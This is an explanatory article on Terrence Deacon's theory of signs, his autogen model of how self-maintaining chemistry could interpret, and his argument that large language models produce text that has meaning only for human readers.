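# Terrence Deacon's theory of signs and its application to large language models

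## What does Deacon mean by icon, index and symbol?

Terrence Deacon is an American anthropologist and neuroscientist, and an emeritus professor at the University of California, Berkeley. His best-known book, *The Symbolic Species* (1997), is about how language and the human brain evolved together. Its central ideas come from a theory of signs that he adapted from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). The theory covers animal calls, gestures and pictures as well as words. Since 2023 Deacon has also applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and argues that their output has meaning only for the people who read it.

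Deacon's interest in Peirce was one of his original reasons for studying the neurology of language, as he told Preosti, Russo and colleagues in *The Human Brain and the Evolution of Language* (2020). His Harvard doctorate was on connections in monkey brains that correspond to the language areas of human brains.

### Peirce's three-part relation

Semiotics is the study of signs and how they come to mean something. Peirce treated a sign as a relation among a physical thing, an object and an interpretant. The physical thing, which Deacon calls the sign vehicle, carries the sign and can be a sound, a mark or a puff of smoke. The object is whatever the sign vehicle refers to. Peirce's term "interpretant" means the effect that the sign vehicle produces in an interpreter, through which the vehicle comes to refer to its object.

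Suppose a walker sees smoke above a ridge and thinks of fire. The smoke is the sign vehicle, the fire is the object and the thought of fire is the interpretant. If no one had seen the smoke, the fire would still have caused it, but the smoke would not have referred to the fire.

Deacon (2022), in *Steps to a semiotic cognitive neuroscience*, gives the interpretant the central role. He describes it as a sign that arises in the course of interpreting another sign. It can be a memory, a muscle movement or something that passes between two people. Smoke, for example, comes before the thought it prompts, but it becomes a sign only once that thought has formed. An interpreter may use or ignore the smoke's colour, its shape and its tendency to occur near fires. In Deacon's account, a system must maintain itself to be able to produce an interpretant.

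### Likeness, correlation and convention

An icon refers to something by resembling it. A cloud is an icon of a face for someone who sees a face in it. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, so a resemblance makes one an icon of the other only when an interpreter uses it. Deacon also counts failing to notice a difference as iconic interpretation, as when a colour-blind person takes unripe fruit for ripe. Some icons are difficult to interpret. A mathematical equation is an icon of the parabola it describes, but only for a reader who knows what its terms stand for and can follow how changes in the equation match changes in the curve.

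An index refers to something through a physical connection or regular correlation with it, as lipstick on a collar or a cough does. The correlation can be arbitrary. Deacon's example is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage where an animal presses a bar for a reward. The rat learns that pressing the bar when a bell rings will bring water. The experimenter chose the bell arbitrarily, but it is an index for the rat because it regularly goes with water. Deacon also counts the alarm calls of vervet monkeys as indices, though they sound nothing like the leopards that provoke them.

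Deacon reserves the word "symbol" for signs that are "doubly conventional", whereas in common usage any arbitrary sign counts as a symbol. The sign vehicle must belong to a conventional type, like a letter or a word, and a shared convention must also fix what it refers to. A smiley typed with a colon and a bracket meets only the first condition, because its parts are conventional but it refers by looking like a face. A military salute is a conventional index. When a faulty computer fills the screen with random letters, the user takes them as an index of the fault, even though people designed letters for symbolic use.

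Icon, index and symbol are ways of interpreting, so a single sign vehicle can be all three. Deacon used smoke as an example in an interview with Nick Jikomes on the podcast *Mind and Matter*. Smoke looks like cloud, so someone may take it as an icon of a cloud. It comes from burning, so it can be an index of fire. And while the cardinals are electing a pope, the crowd outside the Vatican takes dark smoke to mean a vote without a result and white smoke to mean a finished election. A stranger couldn't learn this just by looking at the smoke. A stranger who had only noticed that cheering follows white smoke would be interpreting the smoke as an index. People who know the convention interpret it as a symbol, although it still looks like cloud to them and still shows that something is burning.

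The smoke example illustrates convention well, but it is weaker at illustrating Deacon's requirement that words also be connected to other words. Two colours of smoke form a very small system, and people in the crowd learned through language most of what they need to read them, such as what a pope is and how a vote can fail.

### Why the three form a hierarchy

Deacon holds that one must interpret icons before one can interpret something as an index, and interpret indices before one can interpret it as a symbol. His example in the 2022 essay is a traveller who has never seen a windsock, the cloth tube that airfields fly to show the wind, and who sees one through a window.

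The outstretched cloth reminds her, perhaps only dimly, of other cloth she has seen stretched out, such as flags in a strong wind. These memories are interpretants, and she recalls them only because they resemble the windsock. The memories also resemble one another in a way that the windsock behind its glass does not, because she felt the wind in each of them. This second likeness brings wind to mind, and she can now take the windsock as an index of wind that she neither sees nor feels. A person who had never been out in a wind would get only as far as the first likeness. With practice, the whole sequence takes a fraction of a second and happens without awareness.

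So an index requires a likeness between likenesses. A symbol requires another step of the same kind, a relation between indices. To explain this, Deacon describes how children learn to talk. An adult points at a cup and says "cup". Each utterance of the word is an icon of the earlier ones, and the word goes with the thing often enough to become an index of it. At this stage the child understands the word roughly as Deacon's dog understands "walk". Deacon told Jikomes that the dog gets excited at the word because it takes it to mean that a walk is about to happen. The dog cannot take the word as being about yesterday's walk, or walks in general.

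As the child's vocabulary grows, the pairing becomes unreliable, since people talk about cups with no cup in sight. Learned associations in animals usually fade under these conditions. If the bell keeps ringing and no water comes, the rat stops responding. Words don't fade, which Deacon attributes to the associations they have formed with other words by then. "Cup" regularly occurs with "drink" and "saucer", and a speaker can recover what it refers to from those connections. He compares a language to a thesaurus, in which every entry points to other entries. On this view, a symbol is correlated both with things in the world and with other symbols, and its correlations with other symbols keep its correlations with things from decaying.

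Deacon calls the change "ungrounding". Grounding is what connects a sign to the thing it refers to, rather than to other signs. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad popularized the term. In 1990 he asked how arbitrary marks could become attached to things if explaining them takes more arbitrary marks. Deacon told Preosti and colleagues that icons and indices avoid this problem because the sign vehicle itself contains a clue to what it refers to. A picture looks like its object, and a pointing finger leads to what it points at. A word contains no such clue, so a child learning language has to give up the clue while keeping the reference. Deacon thinks this is possible only because the older iconic and indexical relations survive in the way words combine. A language model doesn't learn words this way, and much of his later argument that it understands nothing starts from that difference.

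The windsock example is a reconstruction of what must go on in someone's head, and nobody has tested it experimentally. Deacon describes the theory of the brain that he builds on it as "highly speculative". The argument from forgetting is better supported, because the fading of unrewarded associations is well established in animals. But it shows only that something other than repeated pairing keeps words connected to their objects. Deacon proposes that this is the web of other words. He also admits that economy of memory does not explain why other species that hear language never make the switch.

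### Sherman and Austin

A few apes may have learned to use symbols in Deacon's sense. *The Symbolic Species* relies on evidence from two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Duane Rumbaugh taught them to ask for food and drink with lexigrams, abstract shapes on a board that each stood for a word, and published the work in *Brain and Language* in 1978. Stefan Leijnen, a computer scientist, describes the training in a chapter of *The Symbolic Species Evolved* (2012), edited by Schilhab, Stjernfelt and Deacon.

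The apes began with six lexigrams. Four named things to eat or drink (banana, orange, Coke and milk), and two were verbs, "give" for solids and "pour" for liquids. To get one of these items, an ape had to combine the item's name with the right verb. The trainers rewarded only four of the thirty possible ordered pairs of different lexigrams: "give banana", "give orange", "pour Coke" and "pour milk". They discouraged the others, including mismatches like "pour banana" and pairs of nouns like "Coke milk".

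The apes learned the four pairs, but the learning did not carry over when the trainers added new foods and drinks. The apes knew that people hand over solids and pour liquids, but they did not use this knowledge to choose lexigrams. They learned the verb for each new item by rote, and they needed more trials as items were added. By Deacon's definitions, they had learned a set of indices, with each lexigram tied to its partner and to a reward.

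The trainers next used lights and sounds to draw attention to the food and drink dispensers, so that the apes noticed when a dispenser opened, even if it was empty. Some apes then began to apply what they knew about solids and liquids to the lexigrams, and no longer had to memorise each new combination.

Deacon infers that these animals had discovered a relation among the signs. The noun lexigrams fell into two groups, each paired with one verb, and the grouping matched the one the apes knew from actual food and drink. Once an ape had seen this, it only had to fit a new lexigram into the system. Deacon takes this to be a small-scale version of the shift from index to symbol. In a passage of the 1997 book that appears in New Learning Online's *Deacon on the Symbolic Species*, he argues that the shift is hard because limits of memory and attention tend to keep rote associations from being recoded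 as a system, and that overcoming those limits depends on the prefrontal cortex, which is unusually large in humans.

The same result has a simpler description. An ape that has learned to press "give" for anything solid and "pour" for anything liquid has a rule about foods, and may not have noticed any relations between lexigrams. A later experiment helps test this. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980), in *Reference*, taught three chimpanzees to label three edible items as "food" and three inedible ones as "tool". In blind tests, two of the three could then classify many other objects on the first trial when shown only the objects' names. With no food or tool in view, they had to get from one lexigram to another. The third chimpanzee, Lana, failed, though her ordinary use of lexigrams was skilled enough to resemble a human's.

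Lana's failure matters more to Deacon's argument than the other two animals' success. It means that an animal can appear to use signs competently and still lack what the other two had, so his distinction between index and symbol reflects a real difference in learning. But the result covers only three animals and two categories, which is far simpler than a vocabulary in which each word bears on thousands of others.

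Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from such work. Lyn and Christopher (2020) argue that apes raised in rich surroundings among humans show remarkable levels of symbolic behaviour, so the capacity for meaningful communication is not unique to our species. Deacon has never denied that some trained animals get part of the way to using symbols. He can accept most of their evidence and reply that a few apes need a laboratory and human teachers to do what nearly every child does unprompted. But that reply makes the difference between humans and apes look more like a matter of degree than the title of his book suggests.

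### The dispute over Peirce

Several scholars of Peirce have objected that Deacon's version is not Peirce's. In the volume edited by Schilhab and colleagues, the philosopher Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen points out that Peirce located the meaning of a sign in habits, which are general ways of acting in certain kinds of circumstances, whereas Deacon focuses on reference and says little about habit. Pietarinen also doubts that Peirce would have accepted symbols as the border between humans and everything else, because Peirce believed in continuity. Peirce counted anything that serves as an utterer or interpreter of signs as a sign user, including inanimate things, and he saw thought in bees and even in crystals.

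Göran Sonesson, a semiotician at Lund University, makes a different complaint in the same book, that Deacon's definition of an icon is too broad. In 1997 Deacon had counted as iconic the case of a bird that overlooks a moth because its wings look like more of the tree, and had held that a portrait works in basically the same way. Sonesson replies that a sign exists only where someone distinguishes the sign from what it stands for, and the bird doesn't, because it sees only tree. He argues that likeness and correlation occur throughout perception but yield icons and indices only when someone also makes this distinction. The third editor, Frederik Stjernfelt, objects to the hierarchy itself. He doubts that icons, indices and symbols are separate enough for one to rest on another, and he thinks what is special about humans is a kind of abstraction, the ability to turn a thought into an object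 of further thought.

In his own chapter of the Schilhab and colleagues volume, Deacon answers by conceding that his 1997 book caused confusion by presenting the hierarchy as a matter of composition. He now says that icon, index and symbol are successive phases in interpreting one sign vehicle, and that indices are not made of icons, nor symbols of indices. He illustrates this with the wax seal on a letter. The reader first sees that the impression matches a certain ring, then infers that the ring's owner pressed it into the wax, and then, knowing what such rings signify in that society, recognises the sender's rank. The wax stays the same throughout, so the distinction between icon, index and symbol lies in the reader's interpretation rather than in the wax. Deacon also claims some support from Peirce, whose larger classification of signs does not allow a sign vehicle to refer in a way that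 is of a higher order than the vehicle itself. De Villiers (2007), in *Why Peirce matters*, defended Deacon's use of the word "symbol" against another critic, the linguist Stephen Cowley.

This partly answers Stjernfelt's objection, since phases of a process need not be separable as building blocks are, but it doesn't answer Sonesson's. The colour-blind fruit picker in the 2022 essay is the same kind of example as the bird and the moth, and by Sonesson's standard the picker has made a mistake without interpreting anything. Sonesson's usage is closer to what most people mean by a sign. Deacon's looser usage is defensible if he is describing the raw material from which fuller interpretation develops, but then he needs to explain where merely failing to tell things apart ends and interpretation begins.

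Whether Deacon has read Peirce correctly matters little for the argument about language models. That argument depends on the claims that a sign vehicle refers to something only through an interpretant and that symbols get their reference by way of icons and indices. Both could be true even if Peirce did not hold them. Deacon also claims that only self-maintaining systems interpret anything. He needs his own argument for this, because Peirce, at least as Pietarinen reads him, allowed for interpreters of almost every kind.

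## Why does Deacon say that meaning needs a self-maintaining system?

Deacon's argument starts from a gap in information theory, the mathematics of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon wanted to know how much a channel could carry and how to protect messages against noise, and he said that their meaning was irrelevant to that problem. In *Information and Reference*, Deacon (2017) accepts this as good engineering but objects that people later began to treat Shannon's quantity as all there is to information.

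### What Shannon's measure leaves out

Shannon measured the uncertainty about which signal will arrive by the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible signal, the sum runs over all the signals, and the result is in bits. Suppose that during a papal election black smoke is three times as likely as white. Then H = −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25), which is about 0.81 bits. Someone who sees the colour clearly has no uncertainty left, so the smoke supplies 0.81 bits on average. If haze leaves some doubt about the colour, the smoke supplies less.

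The calculation uses only the probabilities of the two smoke colours. The result would still be 0.81 bits if the smoke announced football results, or if nobody had ever agreed on what the colours meant. It is also the same for a cardinal's family and for a tourist who doesn't care who becomes pope.

Deacon therefore distinguishes a signal from its reference (what it is about) and its significance (its use to someone). According to *Signs of Artificial Life* (2023), NYU Humanities' summary of one of his talks, he objects that loose use of the word "information" reduces three distinct meanings to properties of the signal.

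Deacon tries to explain reference through physics. Wet sand left alone tends to settle into its most probable state, which is roughly flat. A footprint is improbable, so something must have done work on the sand. Because the print's shape depends on the foot's shape, the print is a physical clue to something outside the sand. A metal detector, by contrast, does the work itself. It uses an electric current to keep its magnetic field steady, and a buried coin disturbs the field. Deacon thinks sense organs resemble the detector, because they too register the world as interference with a process that takes constant work to maintain. Even an undisturbed state can refer to something, as when a silent smoke alarm indicates that there is no smoke.

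None of this makes the footprint a sign. Deacon (2023) says in *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System* that a fly might sense the print and still be unable to take it as standing for anything else.

Significance depends on the interpreter, and Deacon proposes to measure it as "work saved". A walker who learns that a bridge is down saves the walk there and back, but only because she wanted to cross the river. Information saves work only for a system that has some condition it tends towards or prefers. Deacon infers from this that any system able to assess reference must be organised to reach or maintain a state far from equilibrium, as living things are.

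That inference is too quick, because a refrigerator stays far from equilibrium with the kitchen around it, and its thermostat saves work by using information about temperature. The natural reply is that people chose the target temperature because they want cold milk. So Deacon needs a system whose preferred condition is its own, and he needs to explain how it could arise from ordinary chemistry without assuming a purpose at the start.

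### Running down, self-organisation and teleodynamics

He attempted this in *Incomplete Nature* (2011), which asks how purpose and meaning could have arisen in a physical world. *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature* (Logan, 2012) gives a physicist's summary. The book's central idea is constraint, a restriction on what a system can do. For example, burning fuel would expand in every direction, but the cylinder of a car engine lets it expand only toward the piston, so the explosion does useful work. The cylinder does this without adding energy, by ruling out the other directions. Deacon writes so much about absence because constraints work by ruling things out.

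Most physical processes gradually remove constraints. Hot coffee cools to room temperature, and a drop of ink spreads evenly through water. The second law of thermodynamics describes this tendency.

Some processes create order as they run down. When a thin layer of liquid is hot enough underneath, it divides into regular circulating cells. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 157*, Deacon used the example of a whirlpool over a bath drain. The water molecules rotate together and get in one another's way less, so the bath empties faster. But the whirlpool depends on the water in the bath, so draining it faster ends the whirlpool sooner. Deacon thinks self-organising processes generally hasten their own end in this way. He thinks many twentieth-century scientists were wrong to suppose that explaining how order arises was enough to explain life, because organisms also have to keep the order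 from using up what it depends on.

Deacon calls this kind of self-maintenance teleodynamics. Logan quotes him defining it as an organisation that "exists because of the consequences of its continuance". Deacon thinks it can arise when two self-organising processes are linked so that each supplies what the other needs and stops the other from running to completion. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) call a process "terminal" if it just ends when its energy is spent, as cooling does. They call it "targeted" if constraints inside the system turn the tendency to run down towards preserving the system.

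### The autogen

The autogen is Deacon's worked example of a teleodynamic system. In *How Molecules Became Signs*, Deacon (2021) models it on a virus. A simple virus such as polio has a protein shell around a strand of genetic material, and it can reproduce only by taking over a cell's machinery. An autogen would be a virus that needed no host, and its simplest version would have no genetic material.

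It combines two kinds of chemistry that are common in living things. The first is reciprocal catalysis. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. Suppose catalyst A turns one raw material into catalyst B, and catalyst B turns another raw material into more of catalyst A. Once both are present, they multiply until the raw materials run out. The second is self-assembly, in which molecules of the right shape fit together on their own into sheets, tubes or closed shells, much as crystals form.

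Neither reciprocal catalysis nor self-assembly lasts long alone. The catalysts drift apart and can no longer help make each other. Shell molecules assemble only where they are concentrated, and assembling uses them up. But if one of the catalytic reactions also produces the shell molecule as a by-product, shells tend to form where the catalysts are being made, and some of them will close around a sample of both catalysts.

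Inside the closed shell, the raw materials soon run out and the reactions stop. The autogen can then stay inert for a long time. If heat or a collision breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out. If raw materials are nearby, the reactions restart and produce new catalysts and shell molecules until a shell closes again. If enough material has formed, two shells may close instead of one, in which case the autogen has reproduced. If there are no raw materials nearby, the contents disperse and the autogen is gone.

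Over many such cycles, new molecules can replace every molecule in the system. The constraints persist, meaning that the same reactions still happen together in one place. Deacon borrows from the biologist Stuart Kauffman the point that turning a release of energy into work requires constraints, and building constraints requires work. Unlike an engine, which does work to move a car, an autogen does work that rebuilds the constraints that made the work possible. Autogens could also evolve, because a shell sometimes closes around stray molecules, and any that take part in the reactions get copied along with the rest.

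Deacon says that a self-maintaining system has something at stake because it stops existing if it fails to rebuild itself. In his 2023 reply to critics, he describes this in terms of signs. The object is the system's possible non-existence, the sign of it is a breach in its shell, and the interpretant is the chemical activity that closes the breach.

An autogen does differ from a whirlpool, because the autogen's reactions undo the damage that set them off. It is harder to say whether this difference gives the autogen a stake in its own survival. A chemist who knew the concentrations and reaction rates could predict everything an autogen does without mentioning threats or signs. Deacon makes the same objection to self-copying molecules, saying that being copied counts as success only to an outside observer. He therefore needs to explain why being repaired is any different. His answer is that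 repair actively works against the system's own breakdown, while a copied molecule does nothing for itself.

### How a molecule comes to be about other molecules

Deacon's 2021 paper argues against theories that life began with molecules, usually RNA, that could copy themselves. Biologists routinely say that DNA and RNA carry information, but Deacon thinks a strand of DNA outside a cell is just a long molecule, and copying it produces more long molecules. The strand becomes a sign vehicle only when some process uses its structure as a guide to something else. He asks what the simplest such process would be and builds up to it in three versions of the autogen.

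The plain autogen responds to every kind of breach in the same way, so it does not distinguish between them. Deacon counts this as the lowest form of iconic interpretation.

In a second version of the autogen, molecules of raw material stick to sites on the shell that match their shape, and the shell weakens as more of them stick. The autogen therefore tends to break open where there is plenty to rebuild from. Lineages whose shells break too early or too late leave fewer descendants, so natural selection adjusts the threshold for breaking. Deacon compares this to an index. The shell's fragility is correlated with the supply of raw material outside, and this matters to the autogen because rebuilding depends on that supply.

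The third version adds something like DNA, which limits side reactions that would otherwise keep autogens very simple. The more kinds of molecule an autogen contains, the more ways they can react with one another, and most of those reactions are useless or harmful. Five kinds of molecule can form ten different pairs, and twenty kinds can form 190. If nothing limited these reactions, a complex autogen would waste its materials on them.

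Deacon's solution begins with the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, originally served to carry energy. They still carry energy around the cell, ATP being the best-known example. Deacon supposes that an autogen came to produce nucleotides as a by-product and used them to power its reactions. Loose energy-carrying nucleotides would damage a dormant autogen, but linking them into a chain ties up their reactive parts, so they can be stored safely. The order of the units in such a chain would be random, because it makes no difference to storage.

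The chain's sequence slightly affects its shape, and catalysts stick to the stretches they fit best. Catalysts that end up side by side are more likely to react with one another than catalysts at opposite ends. Some sequences therefore promote the useful reactions and suppress the wasteful ones, and autogens with those sequences repair themselves and reproduce better. The catalysts' own chemistry then no longer needs to be selective, because their positions on the chain determine which reactions are likely. Constraints that used to be spread over the whole network of reactions are now duplicated in the structure of a single stable molecule.

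At this point, Deacon says, a molecule has become a sign of other molecules. Its sequence corresponds to a pattern of reactions, but the correspondence has an effect only inside an autogen that has those catalysts and uses those reactions to rebuild itself. In a test tube of water, the same chain would not sort anything. Deacon sees a similar relation in living cells. The order of units in DNA determines the order of units in a protein, although the two substances have almost nothing in common chemically and the match depends on intermediary molecules that the cell itself makes. On his account, proteins or something like them were active first, and nucleic acids later came to reflect that activity.

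The chemistry becomes more speculative with each version. Deacon says the paper falls well short of explaining the genetic code. In his reply, he also admits that the model does not explain how the chain would be copied, although selection could not preserve a useful sequence for long without copying. To explain the copying, he looks to research on RNA replication, though he rejects that field's claims about the origin of information.

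### The commentaries, and whether anyone has built an autogen

The journal *Biosemiotics* published sixteen commentaries on the paper. Some were friendly, such as Joslyn's (2021) *Semiotic and Physical Requirements on Emergent Autogenic System*, which called the mechanism plausible. According to Deacon, none of the commentators argued that a simple autogen was chemically impossible. They disputed whether to call its behaviour interpretation.

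The physicist Howard Pattee, whose 1969 question "How does a molecule become a message?" is behind Deacon's title, disagreed. In *Symbol Grounding Precedes Interpretation*, Pattee (2021) argued that interpretation evolved only later. In every organism, a sequence of units becomes a working protein by folding, which follows physical law and leaves "no freedom or need for an interpreter". Deacon answers that wherever interpretation is said to begin, one still has to explain how a molecule could come to be about anything. That is fair, but it doesn't show that interpretation begins where he says it does. He might have done better to point to the step before folding. In most cells the triplet UGA ends the construction of a protein, while in human mitochondria it adds the amino acid tryptophan. The result at this step depends on the surrounding machinery as well as on the sequence, even if the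 machinery also obeys physical law.

Several commentators thought the autogen too passive because it is inert until something breaks it. Froese (2021), a cognitive scientist, doubted that a system which only reacts to outside causes could have norms of its own, and he rejected the picture of life as beginning with a passive, self-contained individual. Don Favareau, who was otherwise sympathetic, also worried about its reliance on accidental breakage. Deacon replied that dormant seeds, spores and frozen human embryos are also inert until outside conditions restart them, yet nobody thinks they merely react as a stone does. In his view, the agent is whatever system supplies the constraints that direct the work, wherever the energy or the trigger comes from.

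The reply refutes the claim that an interpreter must always be active. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that an autogen does too little to count as an interpreter, because a seed grows into something with a wide range of responses and an autogen only grows into another autogen. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) develops this objection by comparing the autogen with metal beads in a dish of oil, which link up into branching trees under 26,000 volts. The trees repair themselves, move towards sources of charge and bend around obstacles, which looks more purposeful than anything an autogen does. But the experimenters supply the voltage and the dish, so it is unclear whether the trees preserve themselves or are just the form in which the current flows fastest. The autogen's constraints are its own, but it seems unable to respond to finer differences between better and worse conditions.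 Deacon's version with the sensitive shell partly answers this objection, since the shell weakens by degrees. However, the shell can still only break or stay shut, and past selection has set the point at which it breaks.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan asked Deacon to explain briefly, in everyday terms, what "interpretant" means in his new sense. He did not really do so, but answered that an account of the lowest level cannot fully explain thought, and that many layers of interpretation must have evolved between molecules and minds. This matters for applying the theory to language, because even if an autogen interprets a hole in its shell, we learn very little from that about how anyone interprets a sentence.

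The autogen is still a proposal. Deacon (2015), in *Steps to a theory of reference & significance in information*, described it as a thought experiment, though he said chemists could make and test an autogen. He also suggested simulating it on computers to measure the work that information saves. The 2021 paper describes it as a system that does not yet physically exist. Deacon and García-Valdecasas still described it in 2024 as something that could be made, and Zhou (2025), in *Biosemiotics, code biology, and operational interpretation*, also treats it as a thought experiment. None of these works reports a working autogen. Deacon predicts that someone will eventually find natural ones, perhaps in sea water or deep petroleum deposits, and suggests looking for virus-like protein shells that contain no nucleotides. Such a discovery would confirm the chemistry but would not settle the argument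 with Pattee and Froese, who could accept every chemical fact about the autogen and still deny that it interprets anything.

### A first case and a necessary condition

In his 2021 paper, Deacon sets out to find what sort of process is "necessary and sufficient" for a molecule to be a sign. The autogen can only demonstrate sufficiency. If it works as he describes, and if what it does is interpretation, then self-maintenance of this kind is enough to produce an interpreter, but other processes might be enough too.

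In his reply, Deacon says that molecules could have come to be about things in ways other than the one he describes. This is compatible with his claim that meaning needs a self-maintaining system, because those other ways could also have involved such systems. But to show that every interpreter must maintain itself, he needs an argument that does not depend on how the first interpreter arose.

Deacon's work contains the materials for an argument that only a self-maintaining system can interpret signs. An interpretation can be mistaken, and a mistake requires a standard. If someone outside the system sets the standard, as a person sets a refrigerator's target temperature, then the success or failure belongs to that person. A system that must keep rebuilding itself to exist has a standard that nobody had to give it. Only such a system can be right or wrong by its own standard, and so only such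 a system interprets.

The doubtful step is the claim that only self-maintenance can supply standards. Millikan has long argued that they can also come from history. On her view, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping by past hearts led to there being more hearts, and a signal can be false because it fails to do what earlier signals of its type were selected for doing. Self-maintenance matters in this account only because natural selection usually works on things that maintain and reproduce themselves. If some other kind of selection could also establish functions, a system that does nothing to maintain itself might still have standards that no user is currently imposing on it. Deacon himself relies on selection to explain why the sensitive shell breaks at the right moment and why the chain has a useful sequence. He would say that selection can do this only because the autogen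 already had something to preserve, but that is the point in dispute.

It is also unclear how much of its own maintenance an interpreter has to do. A patient on a ventilator and dialysis relies on machines for two vital functions and can still read a newspaper. Deacon can reply that the patient's cells still repair themselves, and that an organism can take energy and support from outside and still count as self-maintaining. But the patient, not the cells, reads the newspaper, and Deacon has not explained why reading depends on cell repair, beyond the fact that the patient must be alive to read.

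Deacon has treated the general claim as settled since at least 2011. In a sentence from *Incomplete Nature* that Logan quotes, Deacon says that computations are insentient "because they are not teleodynamic in their organization". This argument is about feeling rather than reference, but it has the same form as his later argument about language models and is missing the same premise.

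## What does Deacon say is missing from a language model?

A large language model is a program that calculates how a piece of text is likely to continue. Deacon claims that nothing that happens between the input and the output amounts to interpretation.

### From text to the next token

Suppose someone types "The walker saw smoke and thought of". The program splits this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on the list. "Smoke" might become 9,214. The person was thinking of smoke, but the program has only matched a string of letters to a number.

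The model then replaces each token's number with a vector, a long list of numbers. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, as *Language models and psychological sciences* explains. In a step called self-attention, the model adjusts each vector according to the other tokens in the sentence, so "smoke" gets a different vector in this sentence than in one about salmon. The values used in these steps come from training. The model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of human writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the values to make the correct tokens more probable.

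Under Deacon's definition, one vector is an icon of another only if an interpreter uses the likeness between them. A researcher who plots the vectors can use that likeness. The rest of the model's calculation also depends on it, so Deacon has to deny that this kind of dependence is interpretation. His reason would be that the calculation does nothing to keep itself going.

Finally, the model gives every token on the list a score. *LLM DNA* (2025) defines a language model as exactly this, a function from a text to a vector of scores. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

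pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, if the list held only three tokens, and "fire" scored 4, "home" 2 and "rain" 1, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The program picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Someone who reads "fire" on the screen thinks of fire. By Deacon's definitions, that thought is the first interpretation since the user typed the sentence.

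### Deacon's statements from 2023 to 2026

On 30 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Deacon gave a talk at New York University called "In the shadow of Descartes". In his abstract, which Coble (2023) reproduces in *Recordings for N. Katherine Hayles and Terrence W. Deacon Event*, he blames two oversimplifications for the belief that thinking is computing. One is the confusion about information and entropy that he had criticised in his work on Shannon. The other reduces symbols to "conventional tokens linked by a mapping relationship", which he calls a caricature of how language refers. He argues that people can talk about absent things only because this ability grows out of icons and indices in the situations where they use words.

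Deacon uses "tokens" to mean conventional sign vehicles in general, such as written words, not the numbered units in a language model. The abstract does not mention language models, and they don't quite fit the caricature. A program that paired the word "smoke" with smoke would fit it, but a language model relates "smoke" to other words, which is closer to the thesaurus that Deacon uses as a picture of language. So his complaint about language models must be that they have the thesaurus without the icons and indices people built it from.

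The February 2024 Mind & Matter interview, in which Deacon used the smoke and dog examples, also covered language models. The host lists them as a topic in the summary but doesn't attribute any particular view of them to Deacon.

Deacon was blunter in 2025, in two episodes of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness with Sister Ilia Delio. He told her that "artificial intelligence" is a terrible name because what we have is a simulation of intelligence. A computer can simulate the orbits of the planets, but the simulation contains no gravity, mass or velocity. In the same way, he said, AI contains no mind, no value, and no truth or falsity except "that which we impose on it". His comparison holds only if intelligence is like gravity rather than arithmetic, because a computer that simulates addition is actually adding.

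Deacon also said that the simulation is "not grounded", though a few minutes earlier he had called human words "completely ungrounded". Words are ungrounded in his usual sense of the term, while the simulated solar system is ungrounded in the different sense that it lacks the physical properties of a real one. Being ungrounded in the usual sense cannot distinguish models from people, since in Deacon's view everyone who talks uses ungrounded signs. The difference has to lie in the icons and indices that underlie the words.

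In the second episode, *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, he was more welcoming. He said that computers and brains work in totally different ways, and that people who confuse them will not work out how to combine them well. He compared this confusion to the myth of Narcissus, who took his reflection for another person and stared at it until he died, though a mirror is useful to people who know it is a mirror. Delio had likened cyberspace to a collective unconscious, and Deacon applied the phrase to language models, which incorporate nearly everything written in English. He placed them in a long line of tools that take over human abilities. Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, and Deacon agreed that it had, but pointed out that he knows what Socrates thought because of writing.

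The most recent of these statements comes from Daniel Faggella's May 2026 interview with Deacon, *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"*, on The Trajectory. According to Faggella's description of the episode, Deacon regards language models as statistical models, built from human text, that simulate language convincingly "without wanting, knowing, or caring about what is true". The quoted words are Faggella's, but they fit what Deacon told Delio. Both interviews focus more on value than on how words get their reference.

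### The comparison with DNA

Deacon's fullest treatment of language models is *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon, 2025). Deacon and his co-authors argue that a model does for human culture something like what DNA does for a cell. They reject the views that it is an autonomous intelligence or mere programmed mimicry.

The comparison may owe more to the first author, Parham Pourdavood, than to Deacon. Pourdavood is a cognitive scientist at Human Energy, an organisation that studies the "noosphere", the philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's term for the sphere of human thought. Deacon advises the organisation. Pourdavood (2024) presented the comparison under his own name in *AI reframed as an organic evolutionary process fueled by human creativity*, at a conference in Morocco six months before the joint paper. The joint paper's view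 of DNA as a molecule that means nothing outside the living process that uses it comes from Deacon's earlier work.

Pourdavood and his co-authors base the comparison on four features, the first of which is compression. A strand of DNA is far simpler than the activity of the cell it helps to organise, and a trained model is far smaller than the writing it learned from. The writer Ted Chiang made a similar point when he called language models a "blurry JPEG" of the web, because they don't store the exact words. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts the description but argues that compression may be how a model forms internal representations. If so, describing a model as compressed text doesn't settle what else it might be.

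Language models can also compress data in the engineering sense. An ideal code for a token of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so in the invented example "fire" would take about a quarter of a bit and "rain" about four and a half. Better predictions therefore give shorter codes. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a test in which Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model trained only on text, to compress image data. It reduced the data to 48 per cent of their original size and did better than PNG, a format designed for images. This shows that the regularities a model extracts from text are useful well beyond text. Pourdavood and colleagues make a different claim, that the model itself is a compressed record of how people have used symbols.

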